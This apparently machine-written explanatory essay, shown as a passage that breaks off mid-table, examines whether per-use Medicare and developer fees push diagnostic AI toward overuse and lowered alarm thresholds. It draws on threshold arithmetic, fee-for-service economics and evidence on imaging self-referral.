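# Whether per-use payment pushes AI systems toward overflagging and overuse

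## What is paid for, and what counts as overuse and overflagging

Under per-use payment, a seller earns a fee each time someone uses its product or service. American doctors and hospitals have long earned much of their money this way, through a system called fee-for-service that pays them for each visit, test or procedure. Parikh and Helmchen (2022), in *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine*, date the start of such payments for AI to late 2020, when insurers began to reimburse doctors and hospitals for each use of certain image-reading programs. Most of the products at issue are diagnostic programs that take in a scan, a photograph of the retina or a heart tracing and report whether it may show disease.

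Critics of per-use payment worry that doctors and hospitals will run the programs on people who gain little from them, and that developers will tune the programs to raise too many alarms. Either could happen without the other, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other, so it helps to establish who pays whom, and for what, before asking whether the worries are justified.

### How the money moves

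The payer is the insurer or public programme that pays for care, the provider is the doctor or hospital that gives it, and the developer is the company that makes the AI system. Usually the payer pays the provider, and the provider pays the developer under a separate contract. Each contract has its own fee basis, meaning the event that triggers a payment, such as an analysis, a flag, a year of access or a result.

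Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, is the most important payer in this debate. It is run by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). Parikh and Helmchen describe two ways it has paid for AI per use. In outpatient care, a provider can bill a code for each analysis. IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, has such a code. *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI* (Venkatesh, Raza and colleagues, 2022) puts its 2022 rate at $45 to $64 an exam. In inpatient care, Medicare pays a hospital one sum for a whole episode of illness, but it can grant a temporary add-on for new technology. The add-on for Viz LVO, which searches brain scans for a blocked large artery and alerts the stroke team, was as much as $1,040 per stroke episode.

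More often, the payer pays for the scan but not for the software. *A Review of the Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Abdominal Imaging* notes that most AI analysis in the United States is not a billable service. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT* (2026), the physician Lauren Nicola attributes Medicare's reluctance to pay for software that looks for lung nodules on chest CT largely to the risk of paying twice, since existing codes may already cover nodule detection. Software with its own billing code may also go unpaid. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* gives the example of a program that detects heart failure from ultrasound video, whose code took effect in January 2025 but belongs to a category that does not guarantee payment.

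Providers usually pay developers an annual subscription or a fee per case, according to the abdominal imaging review. *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* (Auble, 2026) lists subscriptions, licences and "per-click" fees among the arrangements that CMS has to deal with. These terms need not match those between payer and provider, and the mismatch determines who gains from one more analysis. In the invented figures below, the payer's fee, where there is one, is $50, and the developer's per-click fee, where there is one, is $30. The figures leave out staff time, the small cost of computing, and any income from follow-up services, which are the extra scans, biopsies, visits or treatments that a flag leads to.

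| Payer to hospital | Hospital to developer | Hospital's gain from one more analysis | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 per analysis | Flat yearly licence | $50 | $0 |
| $50 per analysis | $30 per analysis | $20 | $30 |
| Nothing extra | $30 per analysis | –$30 | $30 |
| Nothing extra | Flat yearly licence | $0 | $0 |

"Per-use payment" can refer to arrangements with different incentives. If the payer pays the hospital per analysis and the hospital holds a flat licence, the hospital has a financial reason to run the software widely, but the developer earns nothing more when it does. If the hospital pays per use out of its own budget, it has a reason to use the software less than the developer would like. Both gain from each extra analysis only when the payer pays the hospital per use and the hospital pays the developer per use.

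Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026), a commentary on Medicare's plans for hospital outpatient payment, says that a per-click fee can look like a cost input, a royalty or an incentive to use the software more, depending on the contract. Anna Zink of the University of Chicago and colleagues also raise a concern about price, arguing in Radiology Business' *How will Medicare pay for imaging AI?* that paying clinicians separately for AI "incentivizes AI firms to set a higher price".

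American policy on paying for medical AI is unsettled. In July 2026 CMS proposed to group 36 billing codes under the name "Software as a Medical Service" and to move 21 of them into a holding category while it works out how to value them. It also asked whether to discount the fees when several such codes appear on one claim, which would affect developers that sell several tools for the same scan. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Medicare recognised software as a medical service in a payment rule that November, but that no single standard pathway exists. One pilot programme, ACCESS, pays technology companies directly for managing chronic illness, provided that patients reach set health goals.

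### Thresholds and false alarms

Diagnostic programs of this kind typically give each scan a score. The developer, or sometimes the hospital, picks a threshold, and the program flags every scan that scores above it as possibly positive and needing attention. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a threshold performs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the program flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. A flag on a healthy person is a false positive, or false alarm. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that turn out to be true cases, which is the number that patients and doctors see in practice.

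Take 10,000 scans, of which 100 show the disease and 9,900 do not, and two possible thresholds for the same program:

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 92% |
| Specificity | 95% | 88% |
| True cases flagged | 85 | 92 |
| True cases missed | 15 | 8 |
| False alarms | 495 | 1,188 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 7% |

Most flags are wrong at either threshold, even though both look accurate, because healthy people outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1. A small error rate among the healthy yields more flags than a high detection rate among the sick, so a low positive predictive value doesn't prove that a threshold is badly set.

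Moving from threshold A to threshold B finds 7 more cases and raises 693 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra case. Let *V* be the value to patients of finding one case, and *C* the harm to them from one false alarm, including worry, lost time, radiation and needless procedures. The net benefit is 85*V* − 495*C* at threshold A and 92*V* − 1,188*C* at threshold B, so B is better when *V* is more than 99 times *C*.

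Overflagging means flagging at a threshold lower than the one that gives patients the greatest net benefit. Compared with A, B is overflagging only if the benefit of finding one case is smaller than the harm of 99 false alarms. We can't tell this from the accuracy figures, because it depends on the disease and on what happens after a flag. If a false alarm only requires a specialist to glance at a scan and a found case is a treatable stroke, one found case plausibly outweighs 99 false alarms. That is much less plausible if a false alarm leads to a needle biopsy of the lung and the typical found case is a slow-growing tumour. *AI-based skin cancer detection* recommends weighing benefits and harms in a similar way in dermatology, and also comparing the results with the performance of ordinary care.

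The figure of 99 is demanding because following up B's extra flags finds disease about as often as following up people picked at random. The 700 extra flags contain 7 true cases, or 1%, which is also the rate of disease among all 10,000 people. A hospital that would never send every patient for follow-up should therefore be wary of B, unless the 7 extra cases are unusually serious or treatable.

A program can overflag and still be worth having. If one found case is worth 50 false alarms, then in units of one false alarm, A has a net benefit of 3,755 and B has 3,412. Patients are far better off with B than with no program, and somewhat worse off than with A. This makes overflagging hard to detect from outside, because a trial comparing the program with ordinary care could favor B without showing that A was available.

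### Three ways to do too much

Overuse means giving a service where its expected benefit to the patient does not justify its harms and costs. It concerns whether to run the program on a person at all, while overflagging concerns where to set the threshold once it runs, though some cases are hard to classify.

A well-set tool can do more harm than good in the wrong population. If the program keeps threshold A but is run on 10,000 people of whom only 10 have the disease, it finds eight or nine cases and raises about 500 false alarms, or about 59 for each case found. Assuming, as before, that one found case is worth 50 false alarms, the harm outweighs the benefit, even though the program performs as its developer advertised. Unless a stricter threshold would make the benefit outweigh the harm in this group, the mistake is the decision to scan these people, which is overuse.

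At threshold B, again with a ratio of 50 to 1, running the program on the original 10,000 people is justified, so the analysis is not overused. But the threshold is too low. Each of the 700 extra people flagged has a 1% chance of disease, which at 50 to 1 is too small to justify follow-up. The software's overflagging therefore leads to overuse of other services, in the form of repeat scans and biopsies for these people. A study that counts biopsies will pick up this overuse but can't show whether the threshold or the choice of patients caused it.

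Counts of false alarms have the same weakness. If a hospital doubles the number of scans it runs through the program at threshold A, with the same share of sick patients, false alarms double from 495 to 990 while specificity stays at 95%. The skin-cancer article describes something similar in radiology, where AI made imaging easier, imaging increased, and false positives then led to more follow-up and invasive testing. Evidence of overflagging has to show that the rate shifted at a given level of need or, better, that someone chose a threshold against patients' interest.

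A tool can also be overused without raising any false alarms. If a program repeats a reading that a radiologist has already made and billed for, and the patient's care doesn't change, the fee buys nothing, however accurate the program is. Medicare's caution over lung nodules comes from roughly this fear of duplication.

Overdiagnosis, a separate problem, means finding disease that is really there but would never have caused harm. Such a case counts as a true positive, so it *improves* the measured sensitivity. Suppose that 3 of the 7 extra cases at threshold B are harmless. Threshold B then adds 4 useful finds and 693 false alarms, or about 173 false alarms per useful find, and 3 people may undergo treatment that they did not need. Sensitivity and specificity don't measure this problem, because both are calculated on the assumption that the diagnosis is the truth. A developer could lower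 a threshold and report better sensitivity in good faith, even if most of the extra disease found was harmless.

### When a fee invites overuse

Parikh and Helmchen write that per-use payment may encourage overuse when the fee exceeds the monetary value of the patient's net medical benefit plus the value of the clinician's productivity gain.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the fee is $50 and each analysis saves a doctor a few minutes worth $10. For a patient at high risk, the expected medical benefit might be worth $60, so the total value is $70, more than the fee. For a patient at low risk, the benefit might be worth $5, so the payer spends $50 for $15 of value. Because the fee is the same for every patient but the value varies, a fee that is fair on average will still be too high for some patients.

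The condition for overuse is that the fee exceeds the service's value to others, but a hospital deciding whether to run the program compares the fee with its own cost. Under a flat licence that cost is close to zero, so the hospital gains about as much from analysing a low-risk patient as a high-risk one. If the hospital instead pays the developer $60 per use, it loses money on both, and the low-risk patient will probably go without the analysis even though the condition for overuse is met. A provider has a financial incentive to overuse the service only where the fee exceeds both the provider's cost and the value of the service.

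If an analysis worth $15 uses a few cents of computing and leads to no harmful follow-up, society loses nothing by running it, though the payer has paid too much. Parikh and Helmchen separately warn that payers will overspend as computing gets cheaper unless they keep cutting the rate. Their condition covers both overpayment, which is a problem for budgets, and overuse, which can also hurt patients.

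Parikh and Helmchen give two reasons to expect more overuse of AI than of older devices. An AI program can reach many more patients at a much lower marginal cost (the cost of one more use), and it can produce its output automatically, without a clinician's decision. An MRI scanner has a limited number of slots in a day, and someone has to order each scan, whereas a hospital can set software to analyse every chest CT in its system.

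Venkatesh and colleagues also call the marginal cost near zero. Caroline Pearson, who heads the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, made a similar point to Shryock (2026) in *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down*. She said payers generally set rates by the clinician time a service is expected to take, but technology needs little of that time, and a provider can bill for it "many, many times, very cheaply". She said this is already happening with remote patient monitoring.

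Fees for AI can also be based on existing payments and usage rates instead of cost or time. Venkatesh and colleagues describe a formula that other researchers proposed for the IDx-DR fee. It multiplies $175, the median Medicare payment for an eye exam, by 30%, the share of eligible patients who get one. The result is a little over $50, within the range that Medicare assigned. This figure does not depend on the cost of analysing one more photograph.

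Parikh and Helmchen note that CMS acknowledged in its 2022 physician fee schedule that AI might carry a greater risk of overuse than most devices. They also acknowledged that it could take years to find out whether Medicare's first per-use payments had led to overuse. Their argument at that point was a prediction based on experience with other devices.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that per-use payment pushes AI towards overuse and overflagging rests on five premises, each of which could be false on its own.

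1. **Payment per service raises volume.** Providers who earn a fee for each service give more of them than they would for a fixed sum. The head of CMS, Mehmet Oz, takes this as given: when CMS issued its 2027 physician rates in November 2026, Oz said that fee-for-service "has rewarded volume over value". More volume is not yet overuse, however. By Parikh and Helmchen's figures only 30% to 60% of Medicare patients with diabetes receive the recommended eye screening, so many extra exams there would be care that patients had been missing.

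2. **Volume rises more when the person ordering profits.** A doctor who sends a patient to an unconnected imaging centre earns nothing from the scan, and a doctor who owns the scanner does. Ordering from a facility or machine in which one has a financial interest is called self-referral. The equivalent for AI is a hospital that decides which scans the software will analyse and then bills for each analysis.

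3. **Developers' revenue depends on use or on what flags trigger.** A per-click fee ties revenue to use directly. A flat licence does so loosely, through renewal, since a hospital keeps a product that pays for itself. It may pay for itself through follow-up services: Parikh and Helmchen list earlier or more frequent diagnosis, with the extra procedures that follow, among the ways a hospital could profit from AI without any separate payment. Venkatesh and colleagues worry that such an arrangement would favour diagnoses that bring in revenue and do patients little good.

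4. **Developers control thresholds and design that affect that revenue.** A developer that earns a fixed fee per scan collects the same 10,000 fees at threshold A as at threshold B, so a low threshold pays only where flags or their consequences feed back into revenue. Other design choices bear on volume instead, such as which scans the software analyses by default and how many separately billable results it draws from each.

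5. **Existing restraints do not cancel the effect.** Payers can refuse coverage or review claims, regulators can refuse clearance, and doctors can stop using a program that wastes their time. Parikh and Helmchen accept that coverage decisions and claims review influence how much overuse occurs. The premise does not require these checks to be useless, only too weak to offset the incentive.

Overuse and overflagging depend on different parts of this list. Fees to providers alone can lead to overuse if they raise volume and nothing restrains it, even if the developer only sells a product that works. Overflagging requires a developer, or a hospital that controls the settings, that gains from extra flags and is free to produce them. It could occur under a flat licence, with no per-use fee to anyone, if follow-up services were profitable enough.

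## Does payment per service increase the amount of care?

A doctor paid per test profits from each additional test whose fee exceeds its marginal cost, while a doctor on a salary earns nothing extra. In most markets, we could infer little about the quantity sold from this incentive, because the seller still has to find a willing buyer. Medicine is different because the seller usually also advises the patient on whether to have the service, and an insurer pays most of the bill.

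### How a seller can raise demand

In the 1970s the Canadian economist Robert Evans argued that doctors can use this position to shift demand. Economists call the result supplier-induced demand: care that a patient accepts on a doctor's advice but would decline if they knew what the doctor knows. Talking a reluctant diabetic into an eye exam is not induced demand, because a well-informed patient would have wanted the exam. Induced demand is hard to measure because nobody observes what the well-informed patient would have chosen.

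Patients often can't tell whether they needed a service even after receiving it, as when a follow-up scan comes back clear. Economists call such services credence goods, after Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), who used "credence" for qualities that a buyer can't judge even after buying. Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, showed that if customers can see which service they received, a seller who earns the same margin on every option has no reason to recommend the wrong one. Medicare's schedule of doctors' fees covers more than 7,000 services, and their margins are unlikely to all be equal.

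Differences in profit between treatments seem to affect doctors' choices even in emergencies such as heart attacks. *Physician Incentives and Treatment Choices in Heart Attack Management* uses claims from private insurers, which pay doctors different amounts for the same services. Patients were considerably more likely to get invasive treatment if their plan paid more for it, and the pattern held after controlling for diagnosis and provider.

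Doctors also care about their patients, which should limit the effect. The economists Clemens and Gottlieb, in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (2014), build this into a model. A doctor who supplies *q* units of care at fee *r* and unit cost *c* has a payoff of

(*r* − *c*)*q* − *e*(*q*/*γ*) + *αb*(*Q*)*q*

The first term is profit. The second is the cost of the doctor's effort, where *γ* is the amount of care the doctor can give per hour. In the third, *b*(*Q*) is the health benefit of one more unit when the whole market supplies *Q*, and *α* is the weight the doctor puts on that benefit.

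The model implies that higher fees should have little effect on services whose benefit drops off sharply, such as hip repair, because another repair has no benefit once surgeons have repaired every broken hip. Higher fees should have a large effect on services that do a moderate amount of good for many people, such as cataract surgery. The model also implies that a higher fee makes society better off only if *b*(*Q*) is larger than *r*, meaning that the extra care is worth more than the payer spends on it.

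### Why a fee cut can raise volume

Suppose a practice does 1,000 scans a year at a fee of $100 and a marginal cost of $20, so it earns $80,000. If the payer cuts the fee to $80, each scan earns $60 instead of $80. Scanning becomes less attractive compared with other uses of the doctor's time, which should reduce the number of scans. But the practice also earns $20,000 less at the same volume, which may make the doctor more willing to recommend a scan of doubtful value. Economists call this second influence the income effect.

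In the extreme case, the doctor has a target income and provides as much care as it takes to reach it. Getting back to $80,000 takes 1,333 scans, and the payer spends about $107,000 on them, more than before the cut. Thomas McGuire and Mark Pauly (1991) showed that a single model can produce both this case and ordinary profit-seeking, depending on how strongly doctors react to a loss of income. According to Clemens and Gottlieb, American budget forecasters have assumed something in between, expecting doctors to make up 30% to 50% of a fee cut through extra volume.

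The theory predicts that a doctor paid per service will provide more care than one paid a fixed sum, unless concern for patients, lack of time or lack of demand prevents this. It does not settle whether a higher fee leads to more care.

### A change in Medicare's fees

Clemens and Gottlieb studied a change in doctors' fees that was unrelated to patients' health or local habits. Medicare adjusts these fees for local costs, and in 1997 it merged the 210 payment areas it used for this into 89. Fees generally rose in rural areas and fell in cities. Wisconsin went from eight areas to one while neighbouring Minnesota had a single area throughout, so rural and urban Minnesota could serve as comparisons for rural and urban Wisconsin. Fees rose by an average of only 1.8% in the counties that gained and fell by 1.5% in those that lost.

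Clemens and Gottlieb followed a 5% random sample of Medicare patients from 1993 to 2005. They measured care in Medicare's units, which weight each service by the resources it takes. Before the merger, care was not growing faster in the areas that would gain from it. Afterwards, each 1% rise in fees was associated with about 0.8% more care in the first two years, 2% more in the next two, and 1.5% more from 2001 to 2005. The usual summary is that a 2% rise in fees produced 3% more care. The figures are imprecise, and the 1.5% estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

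The extra care came from doctors giving the same patients more intensive services, not from more patients or many more services. About two-thirds of the response came from relatively elective procedures such as cataract removal, colonoscopy and joint replacement, which made up only a third of all care. For these procedures, a 1% rise in fees went with roughly 4% more care. Fees had little effect on the amount of dialysis and cancer procedures. The model predicts this pattern for doctors who want both income and healthy patients.

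Among about 476,000 people with lower back pain, higher fees seem to have led to more office visits and physical therapy. The effects on spinal injections and surgery, which carry more risk, were indistinguishable from zero, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that these effects differed from the effects on visits. Taken at face value, the results suggest that modest fee changes affect harmless-looking services more than risky ones.

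This study is one of the few that measured patients' health as well as the amount of care. For patients with cardiovascular disease, a 1% rise in fees was associated with about 0.9% more care. Their chance of dying within four years fell by about 0.06 percentage points (standard error 0.04), which is consistent with either no effect or a worthwhile benefit. Hospital admissions for heart attack rose slightly. Patients aged 65 to 74 seemed to live longer. Those aged 75 and over showed no detectable gain in survival, although their care appears to have increased more.

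Clemens and Gottlieb could see deaths and admissions in the claims, but not pain, eyesight or mobility, which cataract surgery and joint replacement are meant to improve. The study therefore provides the least evidence about health for the services that responded most. They also could not establish whether doctors took time away from privately insured patients. If doctors did, the total amount of care grew by less than the increase measured in Medicare.

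Earlier studies had found the opposite response. Thomas Rice's 1983 study of a similar change in Colorado found that doctors made up for lower fees with more volume. Jonathan Gruber and Maria Owings (1996) found that American obstetricians performed more caesareans as falling birth rates reduced their incomes. Clemens and Gottlieb suggest that their result differs because, over several years, higher fees lead some practices to buy equipment that makes further services cheap to provide, and these practices then expand a great deal. The size of the shock may also matter. The income effect should be stronger after a large fall in births than after a 2% change in fees, which hardly alters a doctor's income. Clemens and Gottlieb also tested whether doctors respond differently to cuts and rises, but their data were too imprecise to tell.

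### Studies that assign the payment method

All the doctors in the Medicare study were paid fee-for-service, and only the size of the fee varied. Researchers have seldom managed to assign payment methods at random, which would be the ideal way to find out what happens when fee-for-service replaces a salary or a fixed sum.

Gerald Hickson and colleagues (1987) assigned some paediatric residents, who are doctors still in training, to fee-for-service and others to a salary. The fee-for-service residents saw more well children. *Payment methods for healthcare providers in outpatient healthcare settings*, a 2021 review of 27 studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, rates this finding as low-certainty and treats it as a possible sign of unnecessary care. But well children also come in for recommended check-ups. An earlier Cochrane review, *Capitation, salary, fee-for-service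 and mixed systems of payment* (2000), reports that patients of fee-for-service doctors were more likely than those of salaried doctors to get the recommended number of visits and more often saw the same doctor, though they were less satisfied with access. So at least some of the extra care seems to be care that the salaried doctors' patients were missing.

The 2000 review found only four studies good enough to include, covering 640 primary care doctors. Compared with capitation, a fixed sum per patient, fee-for-service led to more visits and more diagnostic and curative services, but fewer referrals to hospital. The 2021 review has stronger evidence on the size of the fee than on the payment method. Higher fees probably raise the quantity of certain services, and in particular raised child immunisation rates by about 25%, which is plainly not overuse. The evidence was too weak to judge whether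 fee-for-service by itself increases visits or hospital stays. Adding a fee-for-service element to another payment method may raise the quantity of services by about 37%, but that evidence is also of low certainty. Little can be concluded from either review about patients' health.

A trial in Medicaid, an American public programme for poor families, helps to separate the effect of the fee's size from that of the payment method. *Prepayment with office-based physicians in publicly funded programs* describes how researchers randomly assigned doctors who treated children either to capitation, a fixed sum per patient, or to visit fees at twice the usual Medicaid rate. Doctors in both groups also agreed to manage how much care their patients used. Children whose doctors were on capitation did not lose out on primary care visits, but according to Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen, whose own experiment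 is described below, visits were more frequent in the high-fee group. This suggests that a low fee per visit may give doctors little more reason to see a child than a fixed sum does.

Hennig-Schmidt and her co-authors list several studies in which the payment method made little difference. Hospital use in Ontario was no different under fee-for-service and capitation, and in Norway the effect on general practitioners was rather small after allowing for differences between doctors and between patients. Effects can also fade. In 2015 one Vancouver emergency department switched its doctors from hourly pay to fee-for-service while a sister hospital kept hourly pay. According to NEJM's summary, waiting times fell at once but the improvement did not last. This may be partly because emergency doctors don't choose how many patients arrive.

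### Payment experiments in the laboratory

Field studies almost never show how much care would have been best, so they can't separate overuse from good care. *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour* (Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen, 2011) avoids this problem by using imaginary patients. In the experiment, 42 medical students in Bonn played doctors, 20 paid by fee-for-service and 22 by capitation. Each student chose between 0 and 10 services for each of 15 patients. A screen showed the student's own profit and the patient's benefit for every possible choice, so everyone knew which quantity was best for the patient. To make that benefit real, the experimenters donated its monetary value to a charity, which spent it on cataract operations.

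The best quantity averaged 5 services per patient. Students on fee-for-service gave 6.6 and students on capitation gave 4.4, a third fewer. The effect on patients depended on how much care they needed:

| Patient's need | Best number of services | Average given, fee-for-service | Average given, capitation | Benefit lost, fee-for-service | Benefit lost, capitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 15% | 7% |
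| Intermediate | 5 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 9% | 15% |
| High | 7 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 6% | 17% |

Fee-for-service did the most harm to patients who needed little care, and capitation to those who needed more, but only the difference for low-need patients was statistically significant. The average loss across all patients was about 10% under fee-for-service and 13% under capitation.

The students did not choose on profit alone. Only 8% of their choices were the most profitable ones, and a few students chose the best quantity for every patient. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues also estimate that a payer would have spent 16% more under fee-for-service.

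The participants were students earning about €7 each, and they saw each patient's benefit laid out in a table, which real doctors don't. The experiment is good evidence for the direction of the effect and for the claim that the same payment method can help one patient and harm another, but weak evidence for the size of the effect in a clinic. Practising doctors have shown the same tendency, at least when real money was involved. *Distribution of monetary incentives in health insurance scheme influences acupuncture treatment choices* reports an experiment with 50 doctors of Korean medicine. When the payment was imaginary, the fee-for-service and capitation groups prescribed similar numbers of treatments. When the choices affected their earnings, the capitation group prescribed fewer.

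### What happened when Medicare cut imaging fees

Medicare's spending on scans and other imaging by doctors rose from about $7 billion in 2000 to $14 billion in 2006. Congress responded with the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, which stopped Medicare from paying a doctor's office more for performing a scan than it paid a hospital outpatient department, starting in January 2007. The cap cut the fee for the most common MRI of the lower back from $557 to $420, and for a common brain MRI from $1,026 to $611.

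*Medicare* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, covers the first year of the cap on imaging fees. Imaging spending fell by 12.7%, mostly because of the cap, but the number of tests per patient rose by 3.2%. Tests whose fees the cap had reduced grew by 7.4% per patient, compared with 2.0% for other tests. This looks like the income effect, in which doctors do more scans to recover lost revenue.

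The capped tests may have grown faster than the others only because they were already doing so, and the cap may still have slowed their growth. Most advanced scans (CT, MRI and nuclear medicine) fell under the cap, while most X-rays and ultrasounds did not, and advanced scans had been growing faster for years. By GAO's figures, advanced tests per patient roughly doubled between 2000 and 2006, or about 12% a year, then grew by only 3.9% in 2007. CMS asked GAO to compare the two groups' growth before the cap, which would have helped to show whether the cap had slowed growth. GAO declined because its purpose was to find out whether patients had lost access to scans, and they had not.

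The response also differed between doctors. Diagnostic Imaging reported on a study of scans done in doctors' offices in 2007, led by David Levin, a radiologist at Thomas Jefferson University. Among radiologists, MRI volume fell by 2% and CT volume rose by 2.9%. Among other doctors, MRI volume rose by 7.6% and CT volume rose by 18.1%. A fee cut can only raise volume if the people who lose income control the orders. Radiologists mostly depend on other doctors to send them patients, while the other doctors could order scans on their own machines.

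Over a longer period, growth slowed for nearly everyone. Frank Levy, an economist at MIT, and David Lee of GE Healthcare, which makes scanners, studied the years to 2009. According to MIT News, they found that the number of CT scans given to Medicare patients grew by 14.3% a year from 2000 to 2005, 7.1% in 2006 and 1.4% in 2009. Fee cuts can't fully explain this, because the slowdown began a year before Medicare's cap and also occurred among people with private insurance, which the cap did not cover. Levy and Lee attributed most of the slowdown to insurers requiring approval before a scan and to higher deductibles, the amount that patients pay before their insurance starts. They thought the fee cuts contributed by making it less attractive for doctors to buy machines and then use them heavily to recover the cost.

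*Trends in the utilization of outpatient advanced imaging after the Deficit Reduction Act* (Levin, Rao and Parker, 2012) found that cuts of this size did not reduce access to CT or MRI or shift those scans away from doctors' offices. It did find some loss of access to nuclear medicine, where outpatient volume fell 5.7% between 2006 and 2009, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The cap reduced the fee for about a third of nuclear medicine tests, compared with more than 90% of CTs and MRIs, so it is probably not the main reason for that fall.

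### What carries over to software

None of these studies concerns software. Their numbers don't transfer to it, but some of the mechanisms do, most importantly low marginal cost. Clemens and Gottlieb give the example of MRI scans, which cost a lot to set up but almost nothing to repeat. In the practices they studied, doctors other than radiologists performed only 13% of MRIs but accounted for most of the increase when fees rose.

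A low marginal cost also makes volume hard to discourage by cutting the fee. Suppose a hospital earns $400 for a service that costs it $300 to repeat, and $50 for a software analysis that costs it $1. If the payer cuts both fees by 30%, the hospital loses $20 each time it gives the first service and will want to give less of it. It still makes $34 on each analysis. A payer that wanted to remove the incentive through price alone would have to cut the software fee nearly to zero. (This assumes that the hospital holds a flat licence.)

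Doctors are also limited by their own effort in a way that software is not. In the model above, effort grows with every extra unit of care, and Medicare attributes about 40% of the cost of a typical service to the doctor's own work. A program that runs overnight on every chest scan takes none of the doctor's time until it flags something. The analysis itself looks harmless, much like the office visits and physical therapy that responded to fees among back-pain patients, and any harm comes later, from the follow-up.

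Concern for patients probably restrains software less than it restrains doctors. The Bonn students weighed their own profit against the patient's benefit for each of 15 patients, and mostly ended up near the best choice. When a hospital sets a program to run automatically, someone makes that judgement once for thousands of patients, and perhaps nobody reconsiders it for a patient who would gain little.

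The income effect is less likely to carry over. It requires a doctor who could have done more scans all along but held back, out of scruple or a wish for free time, until income fell. A developer that already sells as many analyses as it can cannot respond to a fall in income by selling more. A hospital department with a budget to meet might still behave like the doctor with a target income, for instance by using a program on scans it had previously excluded.

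Software that reads existing scans also has a limit on volume that a doctor with a scanner doesn't, because it can't analyse more scans than the hospital takes. Once a program runs on every chest CT, revenue can grow only if doctors order more CTs or the hospital adds more programs, each with its own fee, to the same scan. Adding programs would resemble what happened after Medicare's fee change, when doctors billed for more intensive care without seeing more patients. Eye screening for diabetes has more room to grow, because the clinic takes the photograph in order to run the program and many patients still miss the recommended exam.

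## What studies of imaging self-referral found

After Medicare cut its imaging fees in 2007, scan volumes grew fastest among doctors who could order scans on their own machines. By then, researchers had spent nearly two decades comparing these doctors with colleagues who earned nothing from the scans they ordered.

In 1990, the radiologist Bruce Hillman and colleagues published an early large comparison of doctors who had imaging equipment in their offices with doctors who sent patients to radiologists. It used a private insurance database and covered 65,517 episodes of outpatient care by 6,419 doctors for coughs and colds, pregnancy, low back pain and, in men, difficulty urinating. The doctors with their own equipment used imaging at least four times as often. *Physicians' utilization and charges for outpatient diagnostic imaging in a Medicare population* (Hillman, Olson and colleagues,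 1992) covered older patients, using 174,800 claims to the health and retirement funds of the United Mine Workers, a coal miners' union. According to Axis Imaging News' *Driving Up Costs*, that study found 1.7 to 7.7 times as much imaging among self-referring doctors, depending on the patient's complaint. An early GAO analysis of almost 20 million office visits found ratios between 1.95 and 5.13.

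In *Self-referral in medical imaging* (2011), Ramsey Kilani and colleagues pooled studies like these and estimated that self-referring doctors were about two and a half times as likely to order imaging as other doctors. Pooling makes an estimate more precise, but it can't remove a bias the studies share.

These studies are cross-sectional, meaning they compare different doctors over the same period, and doctors don't acquire scanners at random. An orthopaedic practice that treats many injured backs and knees has good reason to buy an MRI machine and use it often. Its ratio would be high even if money didn't influence its orders. Doctors also vary widely in how readily they order scans. In Norway, the top tenth of general practitioners referred patients for potentially low-value MRI at three times the rate of the bottom tenth, according to *Variations in general practitioners' referrals to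 low-value MRI examinations in Norway* (2026).

Scott Gazelle, who led a study of self-referral, said in the Harvard Gazette article *Economic motivation could underlie some ordering of imaging tests* (2007) that the gap widened when the researchers controlled for patients' age and other illnesses. This is evidence against the idea that self-referring doctors simply have sicker patients. But insurance claims leave out most of what a doctor learns from seeing a patient, such as how bad the pain is, so these adjustments can't rule that explanation out.

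### Doctors who start to self-refer

A better test is to follow the same doctors before and after they gain a financial interest. GAO's *Higher Use of Advanced Imaging Services by Providers Who Self-Refer* (2012) did this with Medicare claims from 2004 to 2010, alongside two weaker comparisons. Claims don't show whether a scan was self-referred, so GAO inferred self-referral when the same provider ordered and performed the scan, or when the two providers shared a taxpayer number, for instance as members of one group practice.

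GAO first compared trends in self-referred and other scans. Self-referred MRIs rose from about 380,000 in 2004 to 700,000 in 2010, an increase of more than 80%, while other MRIs in doctors' offices and independent testing centres rose by 12%. Self-referred CTs more than doubled, while other CTs rose by about 30%. These figures partly reflect where scans took place. If a practice buys a machine and moves its existing orders in-house, self-referred scans rise and other scans fall without anyone ordering more. Some practices probably did this, because MRIs that were not self-referred fell from 2.44 million in 2006 to 2.21 million in 2010.

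The second comparison covered a single year, 2010, when the average self-referring provider ordered 36.4 MRIs and 73.2 CTs, against 14.4 and 32.3 for other providers. Practice size accounts for part of the gap, but among providers with similar numbers of Medicare patients, self-referrers still ordered 1.7 to 2.4 times as many MRIs and 1.4 to 1.7 times as many CTs. Self-referrers' patients were slightly healthier on average, judging by the scores that Medicare uses to predict spending. However, in four of the 13 specialties that GAO examined for CT, including family practice and internal medicine, self-referrers generally ordered fewer scans.

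GAO's definition probably exaggerates this gap, because it counted anyone who self-referred at least one scan during the year as a self-referrer. In a group with a scanner, a doctor who orders 60 scans is more likely to send at least one to it than a colleague who orders five, so doctors who order many scans tend to be counted as self-referrers whatever their motives.

For the third comparison, GAO identified "switchers", providers who did not self-refer in 2007 or 2008 but did in 2009 and 2010. They had bought or leased a machine, or joined a group that already self-referred.

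| Average scans ordered per provider | MRI, 2008 | MRI, 2010 | Change | CT, 2008 | CT, 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchers | 25.1 | 42.0 | +67.3% | 56.3 | 93.9 | +66.7% |
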